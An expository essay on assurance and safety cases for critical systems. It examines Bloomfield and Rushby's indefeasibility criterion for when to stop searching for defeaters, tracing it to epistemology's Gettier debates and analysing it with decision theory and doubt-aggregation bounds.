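# Indefeasibility as a stopping criterion for assurance arguments

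## Assurance cases, defeaters and the question of when to stop

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property that people will rely on. The property is usually safety in a stated use, and engineers then call the argument a safety case. Manufacturers need one to comply with standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50126 for railways, and some regulators expect one with every submission, as Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues note in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023). A developer writes the case, an assessor reads it, and someone then decides whether to put the system into use.

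Indefeasibility is a proposed criterion for when developers and assessors may stop looking for faults in an assurance argument. The proposal comes from Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London and the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International.

### Claims, argument and evidence

In the 1970s safety engineers began to ask for an argument alongside the test results, explaining how the design and the checks on it together make the system safe. In the 1990s they began to structure the argument as a tree. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give this history in *Assurance 2.0* and describe the parts of the tree. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough for a claim, or why smaller claims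 are enough for the larger one above them.

Take a small piece of software. A controller must close a valve whenever the pressure in a tank passes a limit, and the top claim is that it always does. The developers support this with three subclaims:

- the software passed all its tests
- the tests gave adequate coverage of the conditions that the controller will meet
- the version that the developers tested is the version that they will deploy.

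A test log, a coverage report and a record comparing the tested file with the file on the devices support the subclaims. The argument is that software that behaves correctly in every condition that matters will also behave correctly in use, provided it is the same software. Each subclaim is necessary. Without the subclaim that the devices run the tested software, for example, the log might be from a different program.

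The three may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a very similar example, about whether a test procedure is sound. Their reasoning step includes a further claim, which they call a side-claim, that the listed conditions are the only threats to the soundness of the testing. The side-claim can look like a formality when the diagram is otherwise full, but it needs its own evidence. Much of the difficulty in deciding when to stop comes from claims of this form.

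### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason that, if accepted, would remove the justification for a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) sort defeaters by which of these three they attack. They took the classification from philosophers and logicians who study reasoning that new information can overturn.

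A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. If a technician raises the pressure past the limit on an installed controller and the valve stays open, the top claim is false, whatever the test log contains.

An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The developers used an automatic checker, called an oracle, to decide whether each test passed. If somebody had typed the wrong pressure limit into the oracle, the passes in the log would not show that the software worked, though it might still be good. Diemert and colleagues give another example, in which all the tests pass but the system tested is not the one deployed. The third subclaim about the valve controller addresses that doubt, and many subclaims in real cases probably also began as responses to objections.

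An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The coverage report may correctly show that the tests ran every line of the program, and the developers may have concluded from this that coverage was adequate, even though no test simulated a pressure sensor stuck at a low reading. The valve may in fact close every time, but the developers' conclusion does not follow from the report. Goodenough (2015) gives the general form in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*: test success implies that the system works "unless tests missed important conditions".

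After a rebuttal, the developers must change the system or narrow the claim, whereas an undercutting defeater may call only for more tests. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper distinguishes two kinds of defeater, while Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three. The 2020 paper classes most problems with evidence as undercutting defeaters, including too little testing and an oracle that the developers validated on an earlier version.

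### Why anyone looks for defeaters

People who build an assurance case want it to succeed, which exposes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that the organisations behind its safety case had all treated the case as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for thirty years. Outside review is a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it tends to happen only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. They therefore want developers to look for defeaters while they build the case, much as safety engineers look for hazards while they design the system.

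Some researchers go further and organise the argument mainly around doubts. Their method, eliminative argumentation, derives from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one establishes a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. As Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe it in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, developers try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe instead of confirming that it is safe.

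*Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 Software Engineering Institute paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, sets out the working procedure. They go through a case element by element, looking for counterexamples to each claim, reasons each item of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each inference would fail. Then they try to show that each of these doubts is false, and they record the ones that survive. In this scheme, a successful test has no value until somebody can name the doubt it removes. The 2012 report concludes that if 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a particular doubt about reliability, running 30,000 adds nothing to confidence of this kind.

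BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical devices, adopted the method for a 2018 certification after years of preparing its assurance cases in other ways. The company thinks the method lets people doubt the structure of an argument as well as the evidence, and that it appears to make the case more honest. This is one supplier's impression, with no measurements to support it.

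Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a positive argument with defeaters attached to it as challenges. The choice makes little difference to deciding when to stop, because under either approach the result depends on whether people thought of the right doubts.

### What the count of eliminated doubts measures

If confidence grows as doubts are eliminated, it is natural to measure it by counting them. Goodenough and colleagues write confidence as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts that people have identified and i is the number they have eliminated. 2|4 does not reduce to 1|2 as a fraction would, because two doubts are still open at 2|4 and only one at 1|2. The scale runs from 0|n, meaning no confidence, to n|n, meaning total confidence.

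Their worked example concerns a medical device with a keypad, and the claim that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. Six doubts bear on it:

- the reviewers looked at a design that is no longer current
- the review process was deficient
- the logs are inaccurate
- there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity
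- the people in the trials were not typical users
- the conditions of use were not typical.

The example treats the first four as eliminated and the last two as open, so the score is 4|6.

Suppose the developers run new trials with ordinary nurses on an ordinary ward and remove both remaining doubts. The score is now 6|6, which by definition is total confidence. A month later, a nurse mentions that disinfectant wears the print away until the 8 looks like a 3. This adds a seventh doubt, so the score falls to 6|7. The keypad's design was the same, and just as liable to wear, when the score was 6|6.

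Let K be the set of doubts that the developers have written down, and U the set of relevant doubts that nobody has written down. Then n is the size of K, and a score of n|n means that the developers have eliminated every doubt in K. The score does not depend on U, so it can be perfect even when U contains a doubt about a fault that will one day kill a patient. Worse, a short list is easier to finish than a long one. Developers who think of a single doubt and eliminate it score 1|1, which also counts as total confidence.

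Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They advise readers to look at the doubts that remain and pay little attention to the denominator, and their 2012 report shows how arbitrary the denominator can be. In a program with four blocks of code, one successful test runs through three of them, so counting blocks gives a score of 3|4. The same program has two possible paths from start to finish, and the test follows one, so counting paths gives 1|2. The evidence is identical, and one known doubt remains either way. But looking at what remains helps only with doubts that are on the list, and U may not be empty even at n|n, when no listed doubts remain open.

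Graydon (2016), in the NASA memorandum *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, raises a different objection, that doubts differ in weight but each counts as one. One doubt might be that the developers tested the wrong version of the software, and another that a random memory error corrupted the test report in a word processor. Graydon traces the i|n notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it as a rank. In Cohen's account, each field of science has an established list of variables that have upset hypotheses of a given type before. Researchers order these by importance and test them cumulatively, so a hypothesis that passes test four has also passed tests one to three. Graydon found no published evidence that the simple count works well enough without that ordering.

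The history also matters for completeness. Cohen's n came from a field's accumulated experience of what tends to go wrong, so the list, though it may have gaps, exists before the investigator starts work. The n in an assurance case comes from whatever the people involved happen to think of, and for a new kind of system there may be little experience to check it against.

### The completeness problem

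One could list the worry about missing doubts as a defeater like any other, as in the keypad example. One inference there is that if the developers have dealt with all identified design errors, the keypad design will not cause entry errors. The defeater attached to it is that the developers may not have identified all the relevant errors. But what would eliminate that defeater?

Diemert and colleagues argue that listing doubts only moves the question from whether the subclaims fully support the top claim to whether all doubts have been identified. That question also needs an argument. For a hardware component, the developers might say that experienced people carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic review of how each part can fail and what would follow. This is a real reason for confidence, but experienced people following a good method do miss things, and Diemert and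 colleagues accept that some doubt will remain.

The completeness problem is the difficulty of knowing that a list of hazards, assumptions or defeaters leaves nothing out. Resolving one doubt does not show that there are no others. The 2012 report writes the typical inference in a case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the other letters are defeaters, and it states that the three dots are deliberate. Nobody ever has the complete set of exceptions, because surroundings change and people find uses for a system that its designers never imagined.

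Yet developers have to stop at some point. Stopping too early may leave a defeater for users to encounter in service, while never stopping keeps a good system out of use. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that excessive caution already fills cases with unnecessary evidence and sometimes leads to the rejection of sound systems. Goodenough and colleagues concede in the 2013 paper that one can in principle raise doubts forever. In practice, they write, people stop when a claim seems so obvious that no further doubt is credible, and mark the place on the diagram with a shaded circle. The circle shows an assessor where the developers stopped, but whether they were right to stop there remains a matter of judgement. Developers still need a firmer criterion. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, interviewed practitioners and included stopping criteria among the requirements for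 a new method of assessing confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that work on an assurance case may stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that its developers have attended to every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Anyone can check that each recorded doubt has an answer, but how could a developer or an assessor know that no credible doubt is missing?

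## Where the idea comes from: knowledge as justification that nothing defeats

Rushby took the word "indefeasible" from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, where it describes a justification that no further truth would undo. Philosophers were trying to define knowledge, not decide when an investigator may stop, so Rushby had to change the idea before engineers could use it.

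The philosophers probably borrowed the term from law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took "defeasibility" from property law in 1961 and applied it to contracts. A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange, but fraud may void it even when all three are present. Likewise, a belief can have everything that would normally justify it and still fall short of knowledge because of some further fact.

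### Justified, true and still not knowledge

A long tradition defines knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person S knows a statement p if and only if

- p is true
- S believes p
- S is justified in believing p.

Knowledge requires justification, which excludes lucky guesses. A gambler who felt certain that a horse would win, and was right, did not know it would.

But luck can also enter after the justification is in place. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Looking at a clock normally justifies a belief about the time, yet it seems wrong to say that Alice knows the time. Her bad luck in looking at a stopped clock was offset by her good luck in looking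 when it showed the right time.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gives two counterexamples to the definition. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but those reasons are about Jones.

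Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from a justified belief. Anyone who builds an assurance case relies on something similar, because evidence can mislead and the argument is supposed to carry justification from the subclaims up to the top claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all epistemologists accept that Gettier refuted the traditional definition of knowledge.

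An obvious repair is to forbid reasoning from anything false. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false premise that Jones would get the job, but not Henry's, in an example by Alvin Goldman. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road, happens to glance at one of the few real ones, and believes that it is a barn. He has not inferred this from a false premise, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at almost any of the others. Russell's student Frank Ramsey suggested instead that knowledge must come from a reliable process. Rushby objects that this only moves the problem to defining a reliable process.

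### The defeasibility condition

Peter Klein proposed a different repair in 1971, and Risto Hilpinen proposed much the same one. Mattey (2002) paraphrases their condition in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*. S knows p only if there is no true statement d such that, if S accepted d, S would not be justified in believing p. Such a statement is a defeater, even if S has never heard of it.

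The condition gives the right answer in all three examples. If Alice learned that the clock had stopped, its reading would no longer justify her belief. Smith would lose his justification if he learned that Jones will not get the job, and Henry would lose his if he learned what most of the barns are made of.

The words "if S were to accept d" need some care. de Almeida and Fett (2015), in *Defeasibility and Gettierization*, discuss an objection by Richard Feldman about a man who is sitting in his study and knows that his radio is off. A station is playing a certain song, and the man could find this out only by having the radio on. So if he did believe that the station was playing the song, he would be listening to it, and he would not be justified in believing that the radio was off. The song would then count as a defeater, which is absurd. De Almeida and Fett accept the objection to that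 wording. On their account of the theory, one keeps the person's actual evidence fixed and adds the truth to it. With e for the evidence that S has, the condition becomes:

For every true statement d, e and d together still justify S in believing p.

If somebody tells the man about the song while his radio stays off, he still has every reason to think that it is off.

### Tom Grabit and his mother

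Even in this form the condition is too strong. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson had already shown why in their 1969 paper *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief*, using the example of a library theft.

You see a man steal a book from the library. You know Tom Grabit well and have a clear view, so you believe, correctly, that Tom stole the book. Unknown to you, Tom's mother is telling people that Tom is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. Tom has no twin; his mother has dementia and imagined one, or in some versions she is a compulsive liar.

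Let e be what you saw, p the statement that Tom stole the book, and d the statement that his mother said these things. You are justified in believing p on e alone, but not on e and d together, because you cannot tell Tom from an identical twin. Since his mother did say these things, d is true, so under the simple condition you do not know that Tom stole the book. Most people think that you do know, and that an invented story you did not hear makes no difference.

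Her statement is a misleading defeater, a true piece of information that would undermine a justified belief only because a further fact is missing. Here, the missing fact is that the twin does not exist. Misleading defeaters are common, so if a definition of knowledge counted all of them, people would know very little.

Lehrer and Paxson's repair was to restrict which truths can count. Hauptli (2013), in a *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson*, sets out their successive definitions. In the final one, when e completely justifies S in believing p, a statement d defeats that justification if and only if

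1. d is true
2. e and d together do not completely justify S in believing p
3. S is completely justified in believing that d is false
4. for any logical consequence c of d, if e and c together do not completely justify S in believing p, then S is completely justified in believing that c is false.

The third clause is the main reason the two cases differ. You had neither an opinion about what Tom's mother was saying nor grounds for one, so you were not completely justified in believing that she had said nothing about a twin. Her statement therefore fails the third clause and is not a defeater. Smith, however, had strong reasons to think that Jones would get the job, so he was justified in believing that "Jones will not get the job" was false. That truth therefore meets the third clause and is a defeater.

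The fourth clause closes a loophole. Suppose that you also have excellent but mistaken reasons for believing that you were born in Miami, and let d be the statement "I was not born in Miami, and Tom's mother said that his twin was in the library". Both halves are true, but you are justified in believing the whole false because you are justified in believing the first half false. Without the fourth clause, the mother's testimony would therefore defeat your justification just because it was combined with a statement about an irrelevant mistake. The fourth clause excludes the combination because the part that undermines your justification, the testimony, is not something you were justified in believing false.

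An engineer might find this repair too lenient. Suppose the developers of the valve controller never asked whether the program they tested was the one installed on the devices. A different program was installed, but by luck it also works. The developers had no grounds for believing that the two programs were the same, so under the third clause the mismatch would not count as a defeater. Lehrer and Paxson could answer that such developers were never completely justified. That seems right, but their answer then depends on how much justification counts as complete. Hauptli quotes the philosopher Ralph Baergen, who complains that people rarely if ever reach the highest degree of justification, and that anyone who sets the threshold lower has to explain how to choose it.

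### Defeaters that other truths defeat

Other philosophers, including Marshall Swain, John Barker and John Pollock, count the mother's testimony as a defeater but allow a further truth to cancel it. Once you add that she has dementia and that the twin does not exist, your belief about Tom is as well justified as before. They amend the condition to require that there be no undefeated defeaters.

This fits the example, but it seems to invite an infinite regress. Suppose a hospital record shows that Tom's mother passed a memory test last week, which makes her story credible again. Then suppose the record belongs to another patient with the same surname. Each truth reverses the verdict, and nothing so far shows whether another reversal will follow. Pollock's answer was to require that an argument be "ultimately undefeated relative to the set of all truths", according to the definition given in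 an appendix in the Gifford Archives. Applying that definition would mean surveying all truths, which nobody can do.

Klein later proposed a more precise test, which de Almeida and Fett defend. A misleading defeater undermines a justification only by supporting a falsehood. The testimony threatens your belief only because it supports the false statement that Tom's twin was in the library, and a truth that contradicts this statement restores your original justification. The test also answers an objection by John Turri, who argued that if later truths can cancel defeaters, ordinary Gettier cases will turn into knowledge. Turri's example is a borrowed Lamborghini, but Smith's coins raise the same problem. If we add to Smith's evidence the fact that Jones will not get the job, his justification fails. If we also add that Smith himself will get it and has ten coins in his own pocket, he is again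 justified in believing that the successful man has ten coins. But these facts give him a new justification rather than restoring his original one, which was about Jones.

The distinction carries over well to assurance. If the installed program differs from the tested one but turns out to be sound, the original argument still failed. The developers may write a new argument from new tests, but they cannot say that the old one was right.

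People who know all the facts of a case do not always agree on which defeaters are misleading. In a case by Gilbert Harman, a woman reads an accurate newspaper report of an assassination. Unknown to her, conspirators have since put out altered editions that deny it, every eyewitness but the reporter has taken back their account, and people around her are confused about what happened. Mattey notes that, by Harman's report, about 10% of those who heard the story said that she knew of the killing, 40–50% said that she did not, and the rest were unsure. Yet the denials are as false as the story about the twin. Klein thought that a false assertion may become a genuine defeater when enough normally reliable sources repeat it.

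More important for a stopping criterion, Swain noticed in 1974 that a person can learn a new truth, and so move closer to having all the relevant information, yet end up in a worse position than before. If you hear what Tom's mother said and then stop asking questions, you will give up a correct belief that you had good evidence for and that one more question would have restored. Similarly, an engineering team might abandon a sound design after hearing a plausible but mistaken objection.

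### What Rushby kept and what he dropped

These philosophers' condition concerns what is true, not when to end an inquiry, and it can hold or fail however much anyone has investigated. You know that Tom stole the book although you never checked whether he had a twin. Henry could stare at his barn from the road for an hour and still not know that it was a barn. An unknown defeater also does not make a belief unreasonable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Henry's belief about the barn remains justified, although it is not knowledge.

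Rushby follows the theory as far as the regress and then "part[s] company with epistemology", because only an omniscient being knows what is true and the best humans can manage is well-justified belief. He also thinks that many of the philosophers' distinctions do not matter to engineers. Gettier's successors put much of their effort into devising poorly justified beliefs that happen to be true, and such beliefs are not an acceptable basis for certifying an aircraft. If Alice's reasoning were an assurance case, a reviewer would criticise her for not considering that the clock might be wrong.

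Rushby keeps the idea of a defeater and the demand that none should remain, but he applies the demand to justification, whereas the philosophers applied it to knowledge. He defines a case as indefeasibly justified when no new information would make us retract our belief in it or, "more realistically", when we cannot imagine any that would. The first half of this definition is close to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 observation that people who claim to know something implicitly deny that further information would have changed their view. The second half is Rushby's own, and it makes the condition depend on what people can think of rather than on what information exists.

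The meaning of "defeater" also changes. Klein, like Lehrer and Paxson, requires a defeater to be true, whereas Rushby follows other engineers in using the word for any objection, true or false. Developers need the wider meaning because they usually cannot tell whether a doubt is true when somebody first raises it, and much of their work consists of finding out.

In practice, the philosophers' standard and Rushby's agree about any doubt that people have noticed and cannot answer. If you have heard about Tom's twin and know nothing of his mother's illness, you are no longer justified in believing that Tom stole the book, so you do not know it. A case with a similar gap would not be indefeasible by Rushby's definition. Misleading defeaters that nobody has noticed do no harm under either standard. But if everyone has missed a genuine defeater, either because nobody thought of the doubt or because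 the answer to it contains an undetected mistake, the philosophers' condition fails while Rushby's may still hold. Pollock allowed for both standards. His "subjective" justification uses the same definition without the reference to all truths, and Rushby's criterion is closer to that version.

Rushby gives up the truth condition in exchange for a standard that people can at least try to apply. Reviewers can search for defeaters and put any they find to the developers. The regress also becomes less troublesome, because a chain of objections and answers can end when nobody has a credible reply to the last answer. Rushby expects this to get easier as a case matures, because new objections will increasingly be ones that the developers have already considered or can quickly answer for similar reasons.

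Under Rushby's definition, unlike the philosophers', a case can meet the standard and still be wrong. When the keypad developers had eliminated all six doubts on their list, they may honestly have been unable to imagine a seventh. If so, their case was indefeasible by Rushby's definition until a nurse mentioned the disinfectant, though it never was by the philosophers'. A declaration of indefeasibility in Rushby's sense should therefore carry a date and the names of the people who made it, since a better-informed group, or the same group a month later, might have to withdraw it. It also matters how hard they looked for problems, because people can fail to imagine a problem without trying. Rushby answers that the criterion obliges developers to argue that they have thought of everything, though whether anyone can know that a justification is undefeated is a separate question.

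Philosophers still disagree about the original theory. Valcarenghi (2010), in *Os anulabilismos de Klein e de Swain e o problema de Gettier*, argues that neither Klein's version nor Swain's solves Gettier's problem, while de Almeida and Fett consider the theory the most plausible solution available. Little of this affects Rushby, because he does not need a definition of knowledge. But he also cannot use the theory's successes as much support, since they depend on the truth condition that he gave up.

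Rushby does find support in Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who defined truth through inquiry. For Peirce, a true statement is one that agrees with the "ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring" belief. Rushby also quotes a modern paraphrase that defines truth as what inquiry would never defeat, however far people took it. Russell objected that Peirce had confused what is true with how people find out, but that connection is why Rushby likes the idea. He is struck that two independent lines of thought, fifty years apart, arrived at indefeasibility.

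The likeness gives some reason to think that a belief that keeps surviving serious attempts to defeat it is approaching the truth. But Peirce was describing where belief would settle if investigation never ended. Developers have to stop investigating, and they cannot use his account to work out how far they are from that limit when they do.

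## What the criterion requires, word by word

The wording of the indefeasibility criterion has changed several times since 2020, and some of the changes affect what developers and assessors have to do. Rushby's paper and the first version of the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto, both from 2020, word it almost identically, but a later version of the manifesto words it differently. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) changed the wording again and called indefeasibility the "stopping condition" for both development and assessment. The latest wording is in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a report on probabilities.

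| Wording | What must be absent | How people must stand to it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 paper and first manifesto | new information | there is none, or "we cannot imagine any" | "our evaluation" |
| Later manifesto | credible doubts | "we must be sure" | "the conclusion" |
| 2024 paper | credible doubts | "we are confident" | "the decision" |
| 2025 report | credible new information | there is none | "the assessment" |

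The phrase "we cannot imagine any" was both too strict and too lenient. Anybody can imagine that a saboteur rewrote the valve controller's test log, so nobody could meet the condition if they took it literally. But a team with little imagination could meet it almost immediately. The word "credible" rules out the saboteur unless there is reason to suspect one. The unimaginative team now has to be sure that no credible doubt remains, and it isn't entitled to be sure if it has hardly looked for doubts.

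The later manifesto requires attention only to identified doubts, not to all doubts as the 2020 wording did, because nobody can deal with a doubt that nobody has noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept there that "there will always be some residual doubts". A case can still be indefeasible if people have examined these doubts and made a conscious decision about them.

In the same passage, Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility "is lost when there may be doubts that we do not know about", which is harder to accept. There may always be such doubts, so on a literal reading no case is ever indefeasible. They presumably mean people with a definite reason to think they have missed something, such as keypad developers who have never visited a hospital ward.

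The 2024 paper changed the criterion to refer to the decision instead of the conclusion. Suppose the top claim is that the valve always closes, and an engineer shows that a rare memory error would hold it open about once in ten billion demands. This doubt changes the conclusion, because the claim is false, but it probably does not change the decision to install the controller. Allowing such doubts is sensible, although the developers should also correct the claim, or they will be arguing for something they know is untrue. The 2024 paper also uses "could" where the later manifesto uses "would". "Could" is stricter, because it also covers doubts that may turn out not to change the decision.

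The 2025 report goes back to "information" and "assessment". This is probably a summary and not a change of mind, since the words appear in a short recap of the authors' earlier work, before the report turns to its main topic of how to calculate the confidence an argument provides. The 2024 wording is the most useful for deciding when to stop, because it connects the search for doubts to something people have to do.

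### Three readings

Let R be the set of all doubts that are still open. It contains the residual doubts, which developers have written down and accepted, and every relevant doubt in U, the set that nobody has written down. The condition is then a statement, N:

There is no doubt d in R such that d is credible and d could change the decision.

People can mean three different things when they declare that a case meets this condition.

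- On the factual reading, N is true.
- On the imagination reading, the assessors have tried to think of a doubt that would make N false, and cannot.
- On the confidence reading, the assessors are justifiably confident that N is true.

The keypad developers satisfied the imagination reading once they had eliminated their six doubts, even though the disinfectant made N false. Whether they also satisfied the confidence reading depends on how they had searched for doubts. They would have had good grounds for confidence if they had watched nurses clean the devices and asked hospitals why old keypads fail (which would probably have revealed the problem), but not if they had only reread their own list.

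The confidence reading is stricter than the imagination reading, because someone who can name a credible and decisive doubt cannot be confident that none exists. Neither reading guarantees that N is true, because even justified confidence can be mistaken. The factual reading, like the philosophers' condition, can hold before anyone has investigated, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

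Rushby's 2020 definition gives the factual reading, followed by the imagination reading in brackets. The 2024 wording is closest to the confidence reading, because it requires people to consider and counter doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remain. Their confidence has to come from that process. Whether anyone can verify it is a separate problem.

### "Credible"

Bloomfield and Rushby do not define a credible doubt where they state the criterion. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022, updated 2024) states it twice in almost the same words, but one version requires countering "reasonable" doubts and the other "plausible" ones.

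Rushby calls evidence credible when its weight crosses some threshold, and only then may developers treat the claim it supports as a premise. A credible doubt could be defined in the same way, as one for which the reasons cross a threshold. A competent assessor would take seriously the possibility that the print has worn off, because print wears off other devices, but could ignore the possibility of a saboteur until there was some sign of one, such as dates out of order in the log.

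Under this definition, a doubt can be credible before anyone thinks of it. A competent assessor would have taken the disinfectant seriously if someone had mentioned it, so that doubt was credible all along. A fault that only undiscovered chemistry could explain is not credible on present knowledge, even if it is real. The factual reading is therefore weaker than the philosophers' condition, which covered every truth.

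Credibility is also different from likelihood. If a failure would be very harmful, a doubt with one chance in five hundred of being correct may be decisive, and assessors who dismiss it as incredible will never examine its consequences. Assessors can also disagree about likelihood without noticing, because they use the same words for different probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report repeats the statistician David Spiegelhalter's example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood "fair chance" differently and the confusion contributed to the failure. Similarly, two assessors may agree that a doubt is not credible when one has a chance of one in a hundred in mind and the other one in a million.

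Testing covers only a sample of the conditions that a system will meet, so there is always a credible doubt that one more test might reveal a failure. Rushby calls this graduated defeat and distinguishes it from noetic defeat, in which something wrong or missing, such as a faulty test oracle, removes the whole basis for the evidence. Rushby asks developers to eliminate noetic defeaters and manage graduated ones, which they can reduce with more tests or a different kind of analysis but cannot remove. The assessors of any case that relies on testing therefore have to decide whether the remaining doubts could change the decision.

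### "Could change"

A simple model makes this phrase more precise. Suppose that deploying a safe system brings a benefit of 1, deploying an unsafe one brings a loss of 99, and not deploying brings 0. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of deployment is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p.

Deploying the system has positive expected value only if the probability p that it is unsafe is below 1%, so people should deploy it only in that case. In general, if deployment brings a benefit B when the system is safe and a loss L when it is unsafe, p must be below B / (B + L).

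Suppose the assessors put p at 0.5%. Someone then raises a doubt that the assessors cannot resolve, and they judge that it adds 0.2 percentage points. They would still deploy at 0.7%, so the doubt does not change their decision. Two more doubts of the same size would not change it either, if the assessors considered each one alone. But all three together raise p to 1.1%, and at that level they would not deploy.

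Assessors who start again from 0.5% for each doubt will wave all three through and accept a system that they ought to reject. N is too weak as it stands, because it concerns single doubts. It should read:

There is no set of credible doubts in R that could together change the decision.

Adding the doubts together is correct only if each concerns a different way for the system to be unsafe and no two occur together. If they are independent and can occur together, the total is 1 − 0.995 × 0.998³, or about 1.096%, and the decision still reverses. If the three are the same doubt in different words, p stays at 0.7%. Assessors therefore have to ask how far the doubts overlap as well as how large they are.

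In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this accumulation among residual doubts. They call a doubt minor if its risk is below the threshold for concern but many such doubts together might exceed it. Their example is an automatic code analysis that leaves some questions for fallible people to settle. Of these questions, "10 might be OK, but not 100".

Doubts in U add up in the same way, although nobody can count them. On the confidence reading, if the recorded doubts bring p to 0.7%, the assessors must be confident that everything they have missed adds less than 0.3 percentage points.

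### The value of finding out

The 0.2 points that an open doubt adds to p are an average over two cases, one where the doubt is correct and one where it is not, so very different doubts can have the same average.

Suppose one doubt is that the valve controller's pressure sensor reads slightly low in cold weather. It has a 50% chance of being correct, and p is 0.9% if it is and 0.5% if it is not. A second doubt is that the installed program differs from the tested one. It has only a 1% chance of being correct, but p is 20.5% if it is and 0.5% if it is not. Either doubt, on its own, gives an average p of 0.7%.

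If the assessors could learn the truth about the sensor before deciding, they would gain nothing, because they would deploy whatever the answer. Learning the truth about the program would give them a one in a hundred chance of avoiding a deployment with an expected loss of 19.5. That chance is worth 0.01 × 19.5 = 0.195, about a fifth of the benefit of deploying a safe system.

Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. It is the expected value of deciding after learning the answer, minus the expected value of deciding now, and it is zero when no possible answer could change the choice. A doubt "could change the decision", then, if some answer to it would. The doubt about the installed program should be checked even if it has little effect on p now, because an answer could change the decision and comparing two files might take an afternoon.

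The value of asking a question also depends on which other doubts are open. If a second doubt just like the one about the sensor turns up, p rises to 0.9%. Learning that the sensor does read low would then raise p to 1.1% and stop the deployment, so the question about the sensor, which was not worth asking before, now has a value of 0.05.

Taken literally, though, "could" is too strict. Almost any doubt about safety would change the decision if it proved correct, and some doubts can't be settled in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that is designed to withstand two faults but might one day experience three. Historical records may show that this is unlikely, but no study done before deployment can rule it out. The doubt still adds to p, but after a certain point studying it further is worth very little.

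The assessors could also reasonably stop if finding out about the installed program cost more than 0.195. The 2024 wording does not mention cost, but in the 2025 report Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people can reduce uncertainty at increased cost but cannot eliminate it, and so set a threshold that balances cost and confidence. A workable version of the criterion would then require both that the open doubts, taken together, do not reverse the decision and that no further investigation is worth its cost.

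### Adding up doubts through an argument

A real assurance case may contain hundreds of claims, each with a little doubt. The doubt in a claim is 1 minus the probability that it is true. For several years, Bloomfield and Rushby's most cautious estimate of how much of this doubt reaches the top claim was the sum-of-doubts bound, which Rushby had taken from probability logic.

In a deductive step, the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them, so that claim can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one of several things is false is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Hence

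doubt in the claim ≤ sum of the doubts in its subclaims and side-claim.

The bound holds no matter how the subclaims depend on one another. If the valve controller's developers have 1% doubt about each of their three subclaims and 1% about the side-claim, their doubt that the valve always closes is at most 4%.

The bound grows quickly in larger arguments. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stack steps of this size. The bound on doubt is 4% at the first level, 16% at the second and 64% at the third, and at the fourth it reaches the maximum of 100%. The argument then rests on 256 items that are each 99% certain, but the bound guarantees no confidence in the conclusion. To keep the bound below the 1% threshold, the average doubt per item would have to be below 0.004%.

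The same report applies a similar bound to residual doubts. The probability that a claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that a subclaim is missing, that the evidence is faulty, and that a reasoning step does not apply in its context. But the derivation assumes that people have correctly identified all the residual doubts, so the bound does not cover doubts in U.

In August 2025 the authors added a note to the 2024 paper saying they no longer recommend the bound for general use. They also stopped recommending a related method, which multiplies the confidence in the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in the 2025 report that both methods give very low confidence for the top claim and largely ignore why a claim has several subclaims.

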